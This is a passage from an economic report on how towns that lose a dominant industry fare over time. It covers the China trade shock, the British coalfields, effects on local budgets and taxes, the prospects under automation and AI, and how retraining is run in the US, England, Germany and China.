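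| Change in worker flows between 2000 and 2019 | Effect on jobs in the town |
|---|---|
| More young people, under 18 in 2000, starting work | +840 |
| More adults without a recorded job in 2000 starting work | +520 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +145 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −290 |
| More workers leaving employment | −210 |

These add up to about 1,000 additional jobs. The remaining 50 or so reflect workers who passed age 64. Many of the adults without a recorded job in 2000 were immigrants who later took their first American job in the area.

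Moves from factory work to other local jobs don't appear in the table because they leave total employment unchanged. They equaled only 14% of the lost manufacturing jobs and 6% of the jobs gained elsewhere. Manufacturing shrank mostly because fewer young people started working there, and most of this drop was among people without a college degree.

### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also looked separately at people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, those in a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average were almost one percentage point less likely to have a job than similar workers in a zone with average exposure. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but for every 1,000 of these workers still of working age, 12 fewer worked in a local factory, 16 fewer worked in another zone and 25 more worked in other local jobs.

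The lasting damage was mainly to pay. Workers who started in the bottom third of earners were less likely to reach the top third than similar workers elsewhere. Those in the middle third were less likely to move up and more likely to fall to the bottom, and even those who stayed in local manufacturing were less likely to move up. The best-paid factory workers lost jobs in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. Employment also recovered among workers in well-paying manufacturing industries, though more of them ended up in lower-paying industries.

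These averages cover everyone who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone, including people whose factory did well. Workers who lost their jobs probably fared much worse.

### Did exposed places really gain people?

An earlier study by three of the same economists, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), reached a gloomier conclusion about the places themselves. It used local job counts and census surveys, and found little or no growth in other work to make up for the lost factory jobs. Depending on the data, 74% to 97% of the fall in the ratio of manufacturing employment to population also appeared as a fall in the ratio of total employment to population. The working-age population seems to have shrunk slightly, with the clearest decline among people aged 25 to 39. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew by 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at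 the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether exposed places gained or lost people, possibly in part because the 2021 study adjusted for more local characteristics, including the shares of graduates and immigrants and earlier population growth. When Autor and colleagues adjusted for earlier population growth or age structure in the 2025 study, they still estimated population growth of about 3%, down from about 5%. Exposed zones also did not have unusually many children in 2000, which might otherwise have explained the later arrival of young workers.

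The loss of factory jobs is well established, since both studies find that it lasted until 2019. The rebound in total jobs is less certain because it depends more on the method. There is also some doubt about whether the employment ratio was still depressed in 2019. The 2021 study finds a significant decline for that year, but the margin of error in the 2025 study includes zero for 2019, though not for 2010.

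Autor and colleagues suggest that retirement benefits help explain how a town can lose its export industry and then grow. As former factory workers grow old in the town, Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) bring in money from the rest of the country. That money pays for clinics and nursing homes, whose staff may bring children who need schools. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the kinds of jobs that grew. The 2021 study also found that these two programmes accounted for most of the increase in government payments to exposed places.

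### Why people stay

Housing is one reason people stay. When a town loses jobs, its rents and house prices tend to fall. Suppose a worker's monthly pay drops from $3,000 to $2,400 while the rent drops from $900 to $600. A job in a growing city would pay $3,000, but rent there is $1,600. After rent, the worker would have $1,800 left by staying and $1,400 by moving. A homeowner may no longer be able to sell for enough to buy a house where there are jobs.

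Family and friends also keep people in place, particularly if they help with child care or need care themselves. Many residents of manufacturing regions were born in the state where they live, which may mean they have strong local ties. Others lack the savings to move. Older workers also have fewer years to earn back the cost of moving. In 2000, 52% of American manufacturing workers were 40 or over, compared with 44% of other workers.

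Factory workers have less reason to leave if the places with similar jobs are also in trouble, as they may be. A furniture worker who leaves one furniture town for another will probably face the same imports there. Autor and colleagues can't say which of these reasons matters most, but they found that exposed zones attracted fewer workers from elsewhere. Some governments help pay moving costs, but this would address only part of the problem.

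Departures fell among white workers, but Black, Hispanic and other workers became more likely to leave for jobs elsewhere. College graduates also moved more often, both into and out of exposed zones. A low average migration rate can therefore hide quite different responses within the same town.

Less-educated workers have moved after some other shocks. As examples, Autor and colleagues cite the coal study by Black and colleagues and Foote and colleagues' 2019 research on mass layoffs. But even in coal areas the response may have been slow. American coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In their 2021 study, Autor and colleagues traced the effects across commuting zones until 2019 and found little change in the working-age population for the first two decades. A small but statistically clear decline appeared only in periods ending after 2016, long after employment rates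 and pay had fallen.

Some of the difference from the earlier coal study could come from the size of the areas compared. Black and colleagues used counties, and a commuting zone usually contains several. A miner who moves to the next county reduces the home county's population but may still live in the same commuting zone.

### The British coalfields

Almost the whole British coal industry has closed since the early 1980s. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) examines what happened to men's work in the English and Welsh coalfields up to 2004. It traces the effects of the job losses through labour-market accounting, which tracks employment, unemployment, commuting and the share of men in the labour force together.

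Unemployment figures can understate the effect of a mine closure. In a hypothetical pit village that loses 1,000 mining jobs, 300 of the miners find other work locally, 200 commute to jobs elsewhere and 100 register as unemployed. The other 400 have either moved away or stopped looking for work, and many of those who stopped may be receiving sickness or disability benefits.

Beatty and colleagues found that men's employment recovered strongly, though not enough to replace all the lost coal jobs, and that the recovery varied widely between areas. They also found extensive "hidden unemployment", meaning people missing from the unemployment figures who would probably have jobs in a stronger local economy. Mining does damage workers' health, so not everyone on a disability benefit is among the hidden unemployed. But a man with a bad back who could do lighter work may be unable to keep working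 if the only vacancies nearby involve heavy lifting.

Many people in Britain's former coalfields are still out of work. *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024), by researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, counts just under 600,000 people there who claim out-of-work benefits, with an especially high rate of incapacity claims. In England, 43% of coalfield neighbourhoods are among the country's most deprived 30%. Some claimants are too young to have worked in a pit, so these figures reflect today's weak local economies as well as the old closures.

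The number of jobs in former mining areas has grown substantially, but more slowly than in the main regional cities, according to ITV News' *Former mining areas still face shortage of quality jobs, report finds* (2024). In Thurnscoe and other former coal towns, warehouses have replaced the mines, as BBC News' *Ex-mining areas losing out on 'quality jobs'* reports. The coalfields have the flat land and manual workers that warehouses need, but warehouse jobs are also at risk from the next generation of robots.

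The economist Paul Ormerod is more optimistic. In *Whatever happened to all those miners*, he notes that mining provided over 10% of jobs in 29 local authority areas in 1983, and argues that only a handful remained scarred nearly thirty years after the closures. Some former mining areas have prospered. The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovery. Ormerod looks at employment across whole local authorities. That employment can recover through jobs for newcomers or commuters while former miners remain on benefits. A local authority can also contain both a growing town and an isolated pit village.

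British governments spent money on these places, but much of it supported people who were out of work. Steve Fothergill, an economist who worked on the coalfield research, told Channel 4 News that Britain had stopped subsidising industry but was "paying to keep people on benefit instead". Benefits protected households from some of the loss but did not in themselves create jobs, and they may have made it easier for officials to overlook people who were no longer counted as unemployed.

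### After a recession

Employment can stay low after a local recession even though demand eventually returns. The economist Danny Yagan found that in the American areas hit hardest by the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, unemployment recovered but employment rates still had not by 2015, so the unemployment rate again made local conditions look better than they were.

In their 2021 study, Autor and colleagues extended this analysis to 2019. They estimated how much each zone's mix of industries exposed it to the recession, then followed employment rates in more and less exposed zones. By 2016 the gap between them had shrunk to less than a third of its size in 2009, but then the recovery stalled. In 2019 the employment rate in a zone with average exposure was still an estimated 1.7 percentage points lower than it would have been with no exposure.

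The recovery may have stalled partly because the exposed zones' populations were by then growing faster than those of other zones, which lowers the ratio of jobs to population if jobs don't keep pace. Many of these areas had also grown unusually fast before 2007, probably helped by a housing boom that could not last, so some of the later gap may be a return to normal. In the same study, places that lost coal or factory jobs had no such burst of growth afterwards.

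### Which places recovered better

The North Carolina commuting zones of North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary were among the American zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. Autor and colleagues suspected that such differences affected recovery, so they divided all zones into two groups by their share of graduates.

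The table shows the estimated effects up to 2019 of one additional percentage point of Chinese import penetration, roughly the average increase per decade between 2000 and 2012.

| Outcome | Zones with fewer graduates | Zones with more graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing employment ratio | Fell by 1.7 points | Fell by somewhat less |
| Total employment ratio | Fell by 2.5 points | Rose in the later years |
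| Working-age population | No clear change | Fell by about 9% |
| Income per person | Lower throughout | Close to full recovery from 2016 |

In places with fewer graduates, total employment fell by more than manufacturing employment, so other businesses must have lost jobs too. Places with more graduates did better, but their employment ratios rose partly because people left and fewer were competing for work. A town council that wants to keep its shops and schools may not consider a 9% fall in the working-age population a successful recovery, even if the remaining residents are better off.

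Having a wider mix of industries seems to help too. When Autor and colleagues divided the zones by their Herfindahl index, the damage to employment was mainly in the more specialised zones, with no clear effect on total employment in the rest. But for most outcomes and years, they could not rule out that the two groups had responded in the same way. The 619 more specialised zones also tended to be smaller than the other 103, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depending on a few industries from the effect of being small.

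A large city can also draw on universities and hospitals. After losing much of its industry, Boston grew through health sciences and biomedical research. Pittsburgh eventually recovered from the loss of steel jobs through health care, robotics and software. Philadelphia struggled despite its size and universities. Autor and colleagues regard the successes as exceptions. Across American metropolitan areas since 1980, growth in health care has fallen far short of offsetting the drop in the employment ratio that followed the loss of factory jobs.

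Youngstown, Ohio, had fewer other sources of work when its steel mills began closing in 1977. Its census population fell from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000 in 2020. Some of those who left moved only to the suburbs, so the local labour market shrank less than the city did. But Youngstown shows that a population can keep falling for decades after the first closures, even if few people move in the first years.

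Being near a successful city should help residents of a small town, who can commute to new jobs without selling their homes. There is less direct evidence for this than for education. *Just what should levelling up mean in the coalfields*, an article from the British think tank Centre for Cities, argues that location explains much of the coalfields' difficulty. Pit villages grew up where there was coal, and later attracted factories that needed space and manual workers. Employers in knowledge-based industries want to be near skilled workers and similar firms, which a former pit village can seldom offer. *State of the Coalfields 2024* finds three of the four pit villages it examines, Grimethorpe, Easington and Maerdy, far from full recovery, but presents the fourth, Aylesham, as evidence that even a fairly isolated village can reverse its decline.

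The effect of policy is less clear. Autor and colleagues note that tariffs appear to do little for local joblessness and that few researchers have tested whether aid to places hurt by trade works. Differences in labour law don't seem to explain which American places recovered, since the damage from imports was no smaller in states with lower minimum wages or with laws that restrict compulsory union fees.

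Aid to a town may also fail to help the people who lost their jobs. If a new clinic opens in a former factory town and hires nurses who recently moved there, the town's employment rises, but a former machine operator may be no better off. The operator would need a suitable job or a new qualification. But former factory workers rarely leave, so they can benefit if investment in the town creates work they can do.

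### How far this applies to automation

Chinese imports and automation did not generally affect the same places. Research from 2013, cited in a 2021 study by Autor and colleagues, found that local exposure to the two was only weakly related. Furniture and textile towns faced intense competition from China but had few industrial robots, while car towns had many. Evidence from one shock therefore can't show which towns the other will hurt, though it may show how a town responds once the jobs have gone.

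Some evidence suggests that the response is similar. Autor and colleagues cite 2019 research by Charles and colleagues on manufacturing job losses from all causes, including automation. It found that places that lost more factory jobs after 2000 had larger falls in employment rates and wages up to 2017. Coal is another useful comparison, because both lower demand and changes in how companies mined it contributed to its decline.

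Automation can cut jobs without closing the plant. When imports close a carpet mill, its suppliers lose a customer and the building may stand empty. A mill that automates still buys yarn, may still pay property tax, and needs technicians to maintain the machines. Lower costs may also help it win orders away from competitors. The damage to suppliers should be smaller than after a closure, although local shops still lose sales when the mill cuts jobs. If a plant in another town automates and drives the mill out of business, the effect on the mill's town is much closer to that of import competition.

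Import competition and automation reduce jobs in similar ways. More than half of the long-run manufacturing job loss from Chinese competition came from young people who never entered the factories. The German places that adopted robots also lost factory jobs because fewer young people entered. Counting only layoffs would understate the job losses from both. A town could lose much of its main industry this way without a crisis large enough to attract help.

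Generative AI may affect towns differently from the trade shock, because many of the workers it affects are graduates. Graduates moved more readily than other workers after the trade shock, so job losses in a university town might lead to more people leaving and fewer staying unemployed than in a factory town. The university town's clerks and secretaries may be less able to leave.

The recovery after the trade shock also depended on growth in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Digital Planet projects small job losses to AI in health care, hotels and restaurants. If that is right, a town could still replace lost jobs with work in these services, though often at lower pay. The outlook would be worse if hospitals and schools automated their office work while the local factory was cutting staff.

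## How job losses weaken the local budget

A town that loses many jobs usually loses tax revenue too. Residents who earn less spend less in shops and can pay less for houses, and a shrinking employer may own property worth less. The local government then has less money just as more residents need its services. The size of the loss depends on which taxes the town collects and how much help it gets from higher levels of government. Automation can differ from other causes of job loss because a plant may remain a large taxpayer after cutting most of its staff.

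### From lost wages to lost services

When jobs are lost, revenue from sales and income taxes falls first. Akron, Ohio, relies heavily on an income tax. In March 2020, at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, the city announced unpaid leave for a third of its municipal workforce, according to the National League of Cities' *Cities Anticipate $360 Billion Revenue Shortfall* (2020).

Property tax revenue falls more slowly, because it depends on assessed values that officials update only occasionally. Officials can also raise the tax rate when values fall. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, by Feler and Senses, cites a 2008 study by Lutz, which found that American policymakers offset about 60% of changes in house prices this way. But taxpayers resist increases, and some states restrict them by law, as a speaker pointed out at a Brookings (2026) conference on municipal finance.

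A town that loses revenue can't cut every kind of spending to match. It must pay pensions to its former employees and interest on its debts. Interest alone makes up around 5% of general fund spending by American state and local governments, according to *The Municipal Government Channel of Monetary Policy*. Roads and water pipes also need repairs however few people use them. Youngstown's street network, for example, hasn't shrunk with its population.

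American state and local governments also have to balance their operating budgets, usually every one or two years (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so they can't keep borrowing to pay staff until the local economy recovers. Towns therefore cut what they are free to reduce, such as parks, libraries, bus services and road repairs.

In Germany, too, spending adjusts before taxes do. Helm and Stuhler (2024), in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*, studied municipalities whose grants changed after a census corrected their population figures. Those that gained money adjusted their spending within five years, and those that lost money did so faster. Taxes took more than a decade to adjust fully.

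### The example town's budget

Suppose the example town, with its 40,000 jobs, collects $100 million a year. Property tax brings in half of this and sales tax a fifth. The main employer owns 12% of the taxable property. After the 3,000 job losses, the employer's property is worth half as much, and sales tax receipts fall by 8%. These figures are illustrative.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
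|---|---|---|
| Property tax from the main employer | $6.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Other property tax | $44.0 million | $44.0 million |
| Sales tax | $20.0 million | $18.4 million |
| Grants, fees and other revenue | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Total | $100.0 million | $95.4 million |

Revenue falls by 4.6%, or $4.6 million. If the town can change only 15% of its $100 million in spending, it has to cut that portion by almost a third. If it could change 30%, the cut would be about 15%. The share that the town can change matters as much as the size of the revenue loss, and it depends partly on politics. For example, few councils want to reduce police staffing, even though they could.

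The table leaves out any fall in house prices. If homes make up 60% of the tax base and lose 5% of their value, the town loses another $1.5 million, and the cut in flexible spending grows to 41%. If officials offset 60% of that $1.5 million by raising the tax rate, the cut is 35%.

The town could instead avoid cuts by raising its property tax rate by about 10%, though lower house prices would make the necessary increase larger. Shops with fewer customers and households that have just lost a wage would have to pay more tax.

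In the large city, the same industry provides 3% of jobs instead of 25%. If the revenue losses shrink in the same proportion, the city loses 0.55% of its revenue. If it can change 15% of its spending, it would have to cut that portion by less than 4% to cover the loss. As with job losses, the difference comes from the industry's share of local jobs rather than the city's size.

### How the tax system changes the loss

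American local governments raise an average of about 61% of their revenue themselves across commuting zones, according to Feler and Senses, so they depend heavily on their own economies. The other 39% comes from other governments, mostly the states. Between 1990 and 2007, property tax fell from 80% to 75% of local tax revenue, while the share from sales and licence taxes rose from 17% to 23%. That shift makes budgets respond faster to lost wages.

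English councils depend on two property taxes that respond differently to job losses. Households pay council tax according to what their home would have sold for in 1991, so a fall in house prices does not change their bills. Councils can still lose income if more residents qualify for discounts. Businesses pay business rates according to the estimated rent of their premises. Councils keep only part of this money, and a national safety net limits their losses if that income falls far below an expected level.

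An English town's budget is less sensitive to a plant closure than an American town's, but the council has fewer ways to respond. It generally needs a referendum to raise council tax by more than a nationally set limit. It also depends on central government for much of the rest of its money, and grants can fall for reasons unrelated to the town.

Elsewhere in Europe, local funding varies from Sweden, where municipalities have considerable taxing power, to Belgium, where local and regional governments get most of their money from grants. German municipalities can set their own rates for property tax and for a business tax that rises and falls with profits. A bad year at one large firm can therefore cause a shortfall in a small town's budget, but Germany also redistributes money between richer and poorer areas. Dougherty and Makridis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and local debt*, point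 out that such transfers can offset much of a local revenue gain. By the same logic, they should replace part of a loss.

Chinese cities depend less on the value of existing homes, because China has no general annual tax on them. They have instead earned much of their money by selling developers long-term rights to use state-owned land. When a city loses its main industry, fewer people buy new flats there, so developers bid less for land or stop bidding. The city's land revenue can then almost disappear, whereas an American town still collects property tax on old houses when nobody is building new ones.

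Transfers from Beijing and the provinces cover some of the gap, and borrowing covers more. Municipal and provincial governments and their financing companies borrowed 16 trillion renminbi (more than $2 trillion) in 2024 and 2025, according to IMF estimates cited in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Investment Strategy in China and America* (2026). Some of this money paid for new industry and infrastructure, so the total doesn't measure lost land revenue.

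### What Chinese imports did to American local budgets

Feler and Senses (2017) provide the most detailed evidence on how losing an industry affects local services. They studied the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States from 1990 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007, combining the budgets of all local governments in each zone, including cities, counties and school districts. The figures below come from the working-paper version.

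The shift-share measure expresses each zone's exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $1 billion and a zone has 10% of the country's furniture jobs. The measure assigns $100 million of the increase to that zone. If 100,000 people work there, its exposure is $1,000 per worker.

Like Autor and colleagues, Feler and Senses used Chinese exports to other rich countries to exclude changes in American demand. They reported the effects of an additional $1,000 of imports per worker, roughly the difference between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure in the later period.

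| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 more in imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Number of workplaces with at least 500 employees | −2.9% |
| Local governments' own revenue per resident | −2.9% |
| Transfers from other governments per resident | No clear change |
| Total local revenue per resident | −1.9% |
| Total local spending per resident | About −1% |

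Revenue per resident grew even in the most exposed quarter of zones, by about 16% from 2000 to 2007, compared with about 21% in the least exposed quarter. Services in exposed places fell behind those elsewhere, but most governments there weren't spending less than before.

Property tax revenue fell by 1.5%, much less than house values, though the estimate is not very precise. The small drop fits the evidence that assessments lag behind prices and that officials adjust tax rates. Sales, income and licence taxes accounted for at least as much of the dollar loss, although they bring in far less money than property tax.

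Total revenue fell by $118 per resident, but spending fell by only $44. Most of the gap comes from a $66 drop in revenue from sources such as utilities, liquor stores and the investments of employee pension funds. Feler and Senses are cautious about this revenue because it varies with financial markets and often has a fixed purpose. The rest of the governments' own revenue fell by $48 per resident, almost the same as spending.

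The deepest cuts were in services for poorer residents. Spending per resident fell by 7.7% on public welfare, 6.8% on public housing and 2.4% on public transport. Yet the poverty rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, and child poverty by 0.9 points. Spending on public safety did not change, even though property crime rose by 3.5%.

Education spending fell by 0.9%, but this cut was probably larger in dollars than the cuts to welfare and housing, because schools account for about 44% of local spending and welfare and housing together account for less than 4%. Schools ended up with about 0.2 more students per teacher. At the same time, other research cited by Feler and Senses found that fewer teenagers in these areas dropped out of school, probably because there were fewer jobs for people without qualifications.

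During the 1980s, spending was, if anything, growing faster in the exposed zones than elsewhere, so it had not already been falling behind. *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) also found that the results generally held when the sample was built differently or when zones were weighted equally instead of by population. The effect is therefore not confined to large cities, though this doesn't show that small places suffer more.

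The data end in 2007, before other kinds of jobs grew quickly in places exposed to Chinese imports. Budgets may have recovered along with employment, but many of the new jobs paid less than factory work. Averages over commuting zones can also understate the losses in the municipality where a plant stood, because neighbouring municipalities didn't share the plant's property tax.

### Why transfers did not fill the gap

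Transfers from state and federal governments provided about 40% of local revenue, but on average they barely changed in the exposed zones. One reason is that many grant formulas use population and poverty figures from the census, which is taken only every ten years. Feler and Senses also found no clear change in population, so a town could lose much of its income without qualifying for more money.

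Much of the money that states send to local governments has a fixed purpose. Education, transport and welfare account for 86% of it, and a town can't use a highway grant to keep a library open.

The state may be losing revenue too. Feler and Senses separated each zone's own exposure from that of the rest of its state, although the two tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.42). Local governments' own revenue depended only on their own zone's exposure, but transfers fell substantially when the rest of the state was more exposed. A furniture town in a state with many other industries can therefore expect more help than one surrounded by other furniture towns.

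Payments to households did rise, but only by $17 a year per working-age adult, compared with a fall of $549 in wages and salaries.

### Borrowing and postponed repairs

Governments can put off some of the cuts by spending their savings or delaying investment. Wang and colleagues found that when governments cut spending after Chinese imports grew, much of the cut came from fixed assets, such as buildings and roads. Governments more exposed to the imports also had larger declines in cash and financial investments. Postponing work on a school roof is easier than dismissing teachers, but the repair may cost more later.

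Coal counties borrowed more as cheap natural gas from hydraulic fracturing replaced coal in American power stations. Ochoa and Rapp (2025) found in *Navigating Structural Change* that losing about 300 coal jobs in a year increased local government debt by 14% and raised interest payments as a share of revenue by nearly one percentage point.

Investors also demanded 0.08 percentage points more interest on new bonds. On a $10 million bond, that costs the county $8,000 a year, so the growing debt is a much bigger problem than the higher rate. The increase was three times as large for long-term bonds, which suggests that investors expected coal's decline to be permanent.

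Counties with a wide range of industries largely avoided these effects, while those with few other kinds of work had larger increases in both debt and borrowing costs. This is some of the clearest evidence that depending on a few industries weakens a town's budget as well as its job market. But coal can be an unusually large source of local revenue. Ochoa and Rapp cite a study of 27 coal counties, some of which relied on coal for more than a third of their budgets, a share that a carpet mill or car plant would rarely provide.

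### When an automated plant keeps paying tax

A plant that replaces workers with machines may be worth as much as before, or more. The town then loses wages and sales but keeps its largest taxpayer. The next table uses the same example town and varies only the plant's taxable value.

| | Value falls by half | Value stays the same | Value rises by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in property tax | −$3.0 million | None | +$1.5 million |
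| Change in sales tax | −$1.6 million | −$1.6 million | −$1.6 million |
| Change in total revenue | −4.6% | −1.6% | −0.1% |
| Cut in flexible spending | 31% | 11% | 1% |

In the last case, the town's revenue would stay stable even though 3,000 jobs had gone. Residents would still need more help, so the same revenue would not be enough to maintain the level of service for everyone who needed it. But the town would have money to respond with, unlike after a closure.

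The effect on the local budget depends on whether the town can tax the new machines. Many American states tax business equipment as property, but others exempt it, and towns often give up some of the tax for years to attract or keep a plant. Machines also lose taxable value as they age. English business rates generally exclude production machinery, so replacing workers with robots may not raise a factory's bill.

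A town that taxes wages would lose revenue regardless of the plant's value. If the example town got half of its money from a local income tax and total wages fell by 7.5%, its revenue would fall by 3.75%. In Germany, when a firm has plants in several municipalities, each one's share of the business tax base generally depends on the wages paid there. Automating one plant could therefore raise the firm's profits while shifting more of the tax to other towns.

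Data centres weaken the link between jobs and tax revenue further, since they employ few people but contain a great deal of expensive equipment. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* describes them as particularly large contributors to local budgets, but warns that badly designed taxes can drive them elsewhere. A former factory town that attracted one could repair its budget without replacing many of the lost jobs.

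Profits from automation are harder for a town to tax because the owners often live somewhere else. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a similar problem for whole countries, though it doesn't include job losses. In its main scenario for the European Union, automation reduces the deficit by 1.5% of value added if public services stay the same in real terms. But if foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, pressure on public finances rises. A small town whose plant belongs to distant shareholders is closer to this second case.

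Evidence on robots suggests the favourable case has not been typical in the United States. *Industrial automation and local public goods* (Spreen, Wang and Yang, 2025) found that state and local governments more exposed to automation had significant declines in revenue and spending per resident. The cuts were mainly to school spending and came mostly from reduced state support. Students' test scores also fell.

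State support fell, whereas transfers hardly changed on average in the trade study. The difference may arise because robots are concentrated in a few states, particularly Michigan, so many towns in the same state lost jobs together. State governments also rely more on income and sales taxes than local governments do. A town could therefore keep the property tax from an automated plant and still have less money for its schools because the state was short of revenue.

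Research from Japan has encouraged a more hopeful view. Robots there may help pay for more attractive places to live, according to a commentary on LSE Blogs. If people then moved in, the share of residents with a job could fall even without job losses. However, according to the commentary, the effects on local taxes and spending may not be the same in countries with different systems.

Automation could also reduce some public costs, though not necessarily the town's. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) found that Americans in areas with more robots applied less often for disability insurance, perhaps because more older workers were able to stay in work. The savings would go to the federal government, which pays for the programme. The paper also found no fall in the employment ratio in commuting zones exposed to robots, which conflicts with Acemoglu and Restrepo's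 results.

There is little direct evidence on AI and local budgets. Dougherty and Makridis report that American counties with more job advertisements for AI specialists have lower borrowing costs, apparently because those counties attract educated workers and property values rise. In Belgium, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden, they found higher borrowing costs where AI jobs were more common. But they had only 152 observations for these countries, and the link became negative and statistically insignificant when they compared each region with itself over time. Both results concern places that hire AI specialists, so they don't show what happens to budgets where AI replaces clerks.

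College towns and small state capitals, where many of the most vulnerable clerical workers live, get little property tax from their main employers, because American public universities and government offices generally pay none. If these employers used software to cut administrative staff, local shops would lose sales and demand for housing would fall, with little property tax from the employer to offset the loss.

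## Who runs retraining, and what a small administration can manage

Town governments rarely run retraining themselves. A national government or an unemployment insurance fund usually pays for it, colleges and private schools teach the courses, and an employment office decides who can take them. But someone local has to hear about layoffs early, find the people affected and know which employers are hiring. That takes administrative capacity, meaning the staff, skills, data and partners a government needs to design, win funding for and run a programme. Small towns tend to have little of it, so it matters a lot which tasks a country leaves to them.

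### From the first notice to the final report

American employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure that will put 50 or more people out of work. The mayor or another chief elected official receives a copy. If the plant stays open, the rule covers only layoffs of at least 500 people, or of at least 50 who make up a third of the site's staff. If all 10,000 main-industry jobs in the example town were at one plant, the employer could dismiss 400 people at once without giving notice, and would never have to give notice if it reduced staff through retirements. To learn of such plans, an official has to visit employers regularly and ask which machines they intend to buy. In a small town, this usually falls to one economic development officer, whose main job is to attract firms.

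Workers are easiest to reach before they leave, when advisers can meet a whole shift at the plant. Afterwards, their names are in payroll files and unemployment insurance records, which the town usually cannot see because of privacy rules. People who lose jobs at suppliers and shops months later are not on any list. Older workers may not know what help exists, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended that the Department of Labor make them more aware of job centres. Staffing is also difficult. If a third of the town's 3,000 displaced workers ask for help and each adviser can handle 100 people, the town needs ten advisers within weeks but may not need them two years later.

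Someone then has to judge which skills local employers will want. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds local figures that would reveal a single employer's business, so the published data are thinnest in towns that depend on one plant. Job advertisements help, but a small town has few of them. If the example town has two or three openings for machinery mechanics, a class of twenty would produce far more mechanics than the town needs. *AI Is Exposing America's Broken Jobs System* (Lalla, 2026) describes the mayor of a midsized city whose staff could not predict which local jobs were most at risk from AI. Lalla thinks the bigger problem was that employers, colleges and public agencies had no shared data on who was hiring and where layoffs were starting.

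Few towns can build their own course, because most of the cost is the same for a small class as for a large one. If an instructor and equipment cost $150,000 a year, training costs $15,000 per person for a class of ten and $3,750 per person for a class of forty. Towns therefore buy places from a college, and they need someone who can write the contract and check the results. Rice (2026), in *Local Economies in Motion*, reports that leaders at a National League of Cities forum relied heavily on community colleges. The leaders also described graduates qualified for jobs that did not exist locally, while jobs in health care and manufacturing went unfilled.

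Trainees need an income while they study. Unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most American states and less in some, so trainees on a 40-week course go without them for at least 14 weeks. Barbara Dawes, who runs a workforce board in West Virginia, told County News that some residents can't wait two or three years for a degree because "they need money now". A caseworker may be able to combine benefits, child care and travel money from several agencies, but a small town controls none of these and can't promise they will last until the course ends.

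Small towns have few employers to place people with, although they should be better at placement because an official who knows every large employer can telephone the person who does the hiring. Dawes's board arranges on-the-job training, which lets people earn wages while they train, but many rural areas have too few suitable candidates even with training, so a new employer may choose a larger place.

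The last task is reporting to the funder. American programmes must record whether participants have jobs and what they earn for up to a year after they leave the programme, which requires an accountant and access to state wage records. The chief local elected official is also liable for any misuse of the grant. An office with two employees may prioritise helping workers, fall behind on its records and have to return money it spent sensibly.

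### Four national systems

| Country | Main source of money | Who arranges training | What a small town does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal grants, passed on by states | Local workforce boards, many covering several counties | Helps to choose the board, keeps contact with employers and seeks extra grants |
| England | National budget for adult skills | Combined authorities, or the national government where there are none | Works with colleges and may run some adult classes |
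| Germany | Contributions from employers and workers | Local offices of the national employment agency | Cooperates with the agency and local firms |
| China | Unemployment insurance funds and government employment subsidies | City and county labour bureaus | Approves schools, checks attendance and pays subsidies |

### American workforce boards

The main American law on retraining is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and the One-Stop Delivery System* (2022) sets out its rules. Governors divide their states into local areas, each with a workforce board and at least one full job centre. A board has at least 19 members, most of whom must come from business. Local elected officials appoint the members. If an area covers several governments, their officials must agree on how to make the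 appointments, so a small town's mayor may have little influence.

Boards plan services, choose who runs the job centres and oversee spending. A worker who qualifies for training receives an account to spend on a course from a state-approved list. The training must lead to an occupation in demand locally or somewhere the worker is willing to move. Eligibility doesn't depend on why the worker lost the job, so nobody has to prove that automation was the cause.

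Federal money for displaced workers arrives late. The Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026) announces $1.095 billion for the states, available in two parts in July and October 2026. Each state's amount depends on its share of three national totals from October 2024 to September 2025: unemployed people, long-term unemployed people and unemployment above a set rate. On the same schedule, a job lost in October 2025 would first affect the money released in July 2027, 21 months later.

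A state's share also can't rise above 130% or fall below 90% of the previous year's share. A state that received 2% of the money one year could receive at most 2.6% the next, however many plants closed. The limits address a problem with the formula under the previous law. The Congressional Research Service's *WIA Dislocated Worker Program State Formula Grants* (2011) found that the earlier formula exaggerated swings in unemployment and caused large yearly changes in funding. Steadier funding makes it easier to keep trained staff, but it responds less to sudden job losses.

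One town's layoffs barely change a state's share, because $1.095 billion divided among roughly 7 million unemployed Americans is about $156 each. Governors may also keep up to 40% of their state's share, including up to 25% for "rapid response", which means sending advisers to a plant when it announces a closure or mass layoff. Arizona passes some of its rapid response money to local areas. According to the Workforce Arizona Council (2025), each area was to get $195,997 regardless of population, while the state department kept $3.8 million. An equal split favours small areas, but that sum would pay for perhaps two employees, or provide $65 for each of 3,000 displaced workers.

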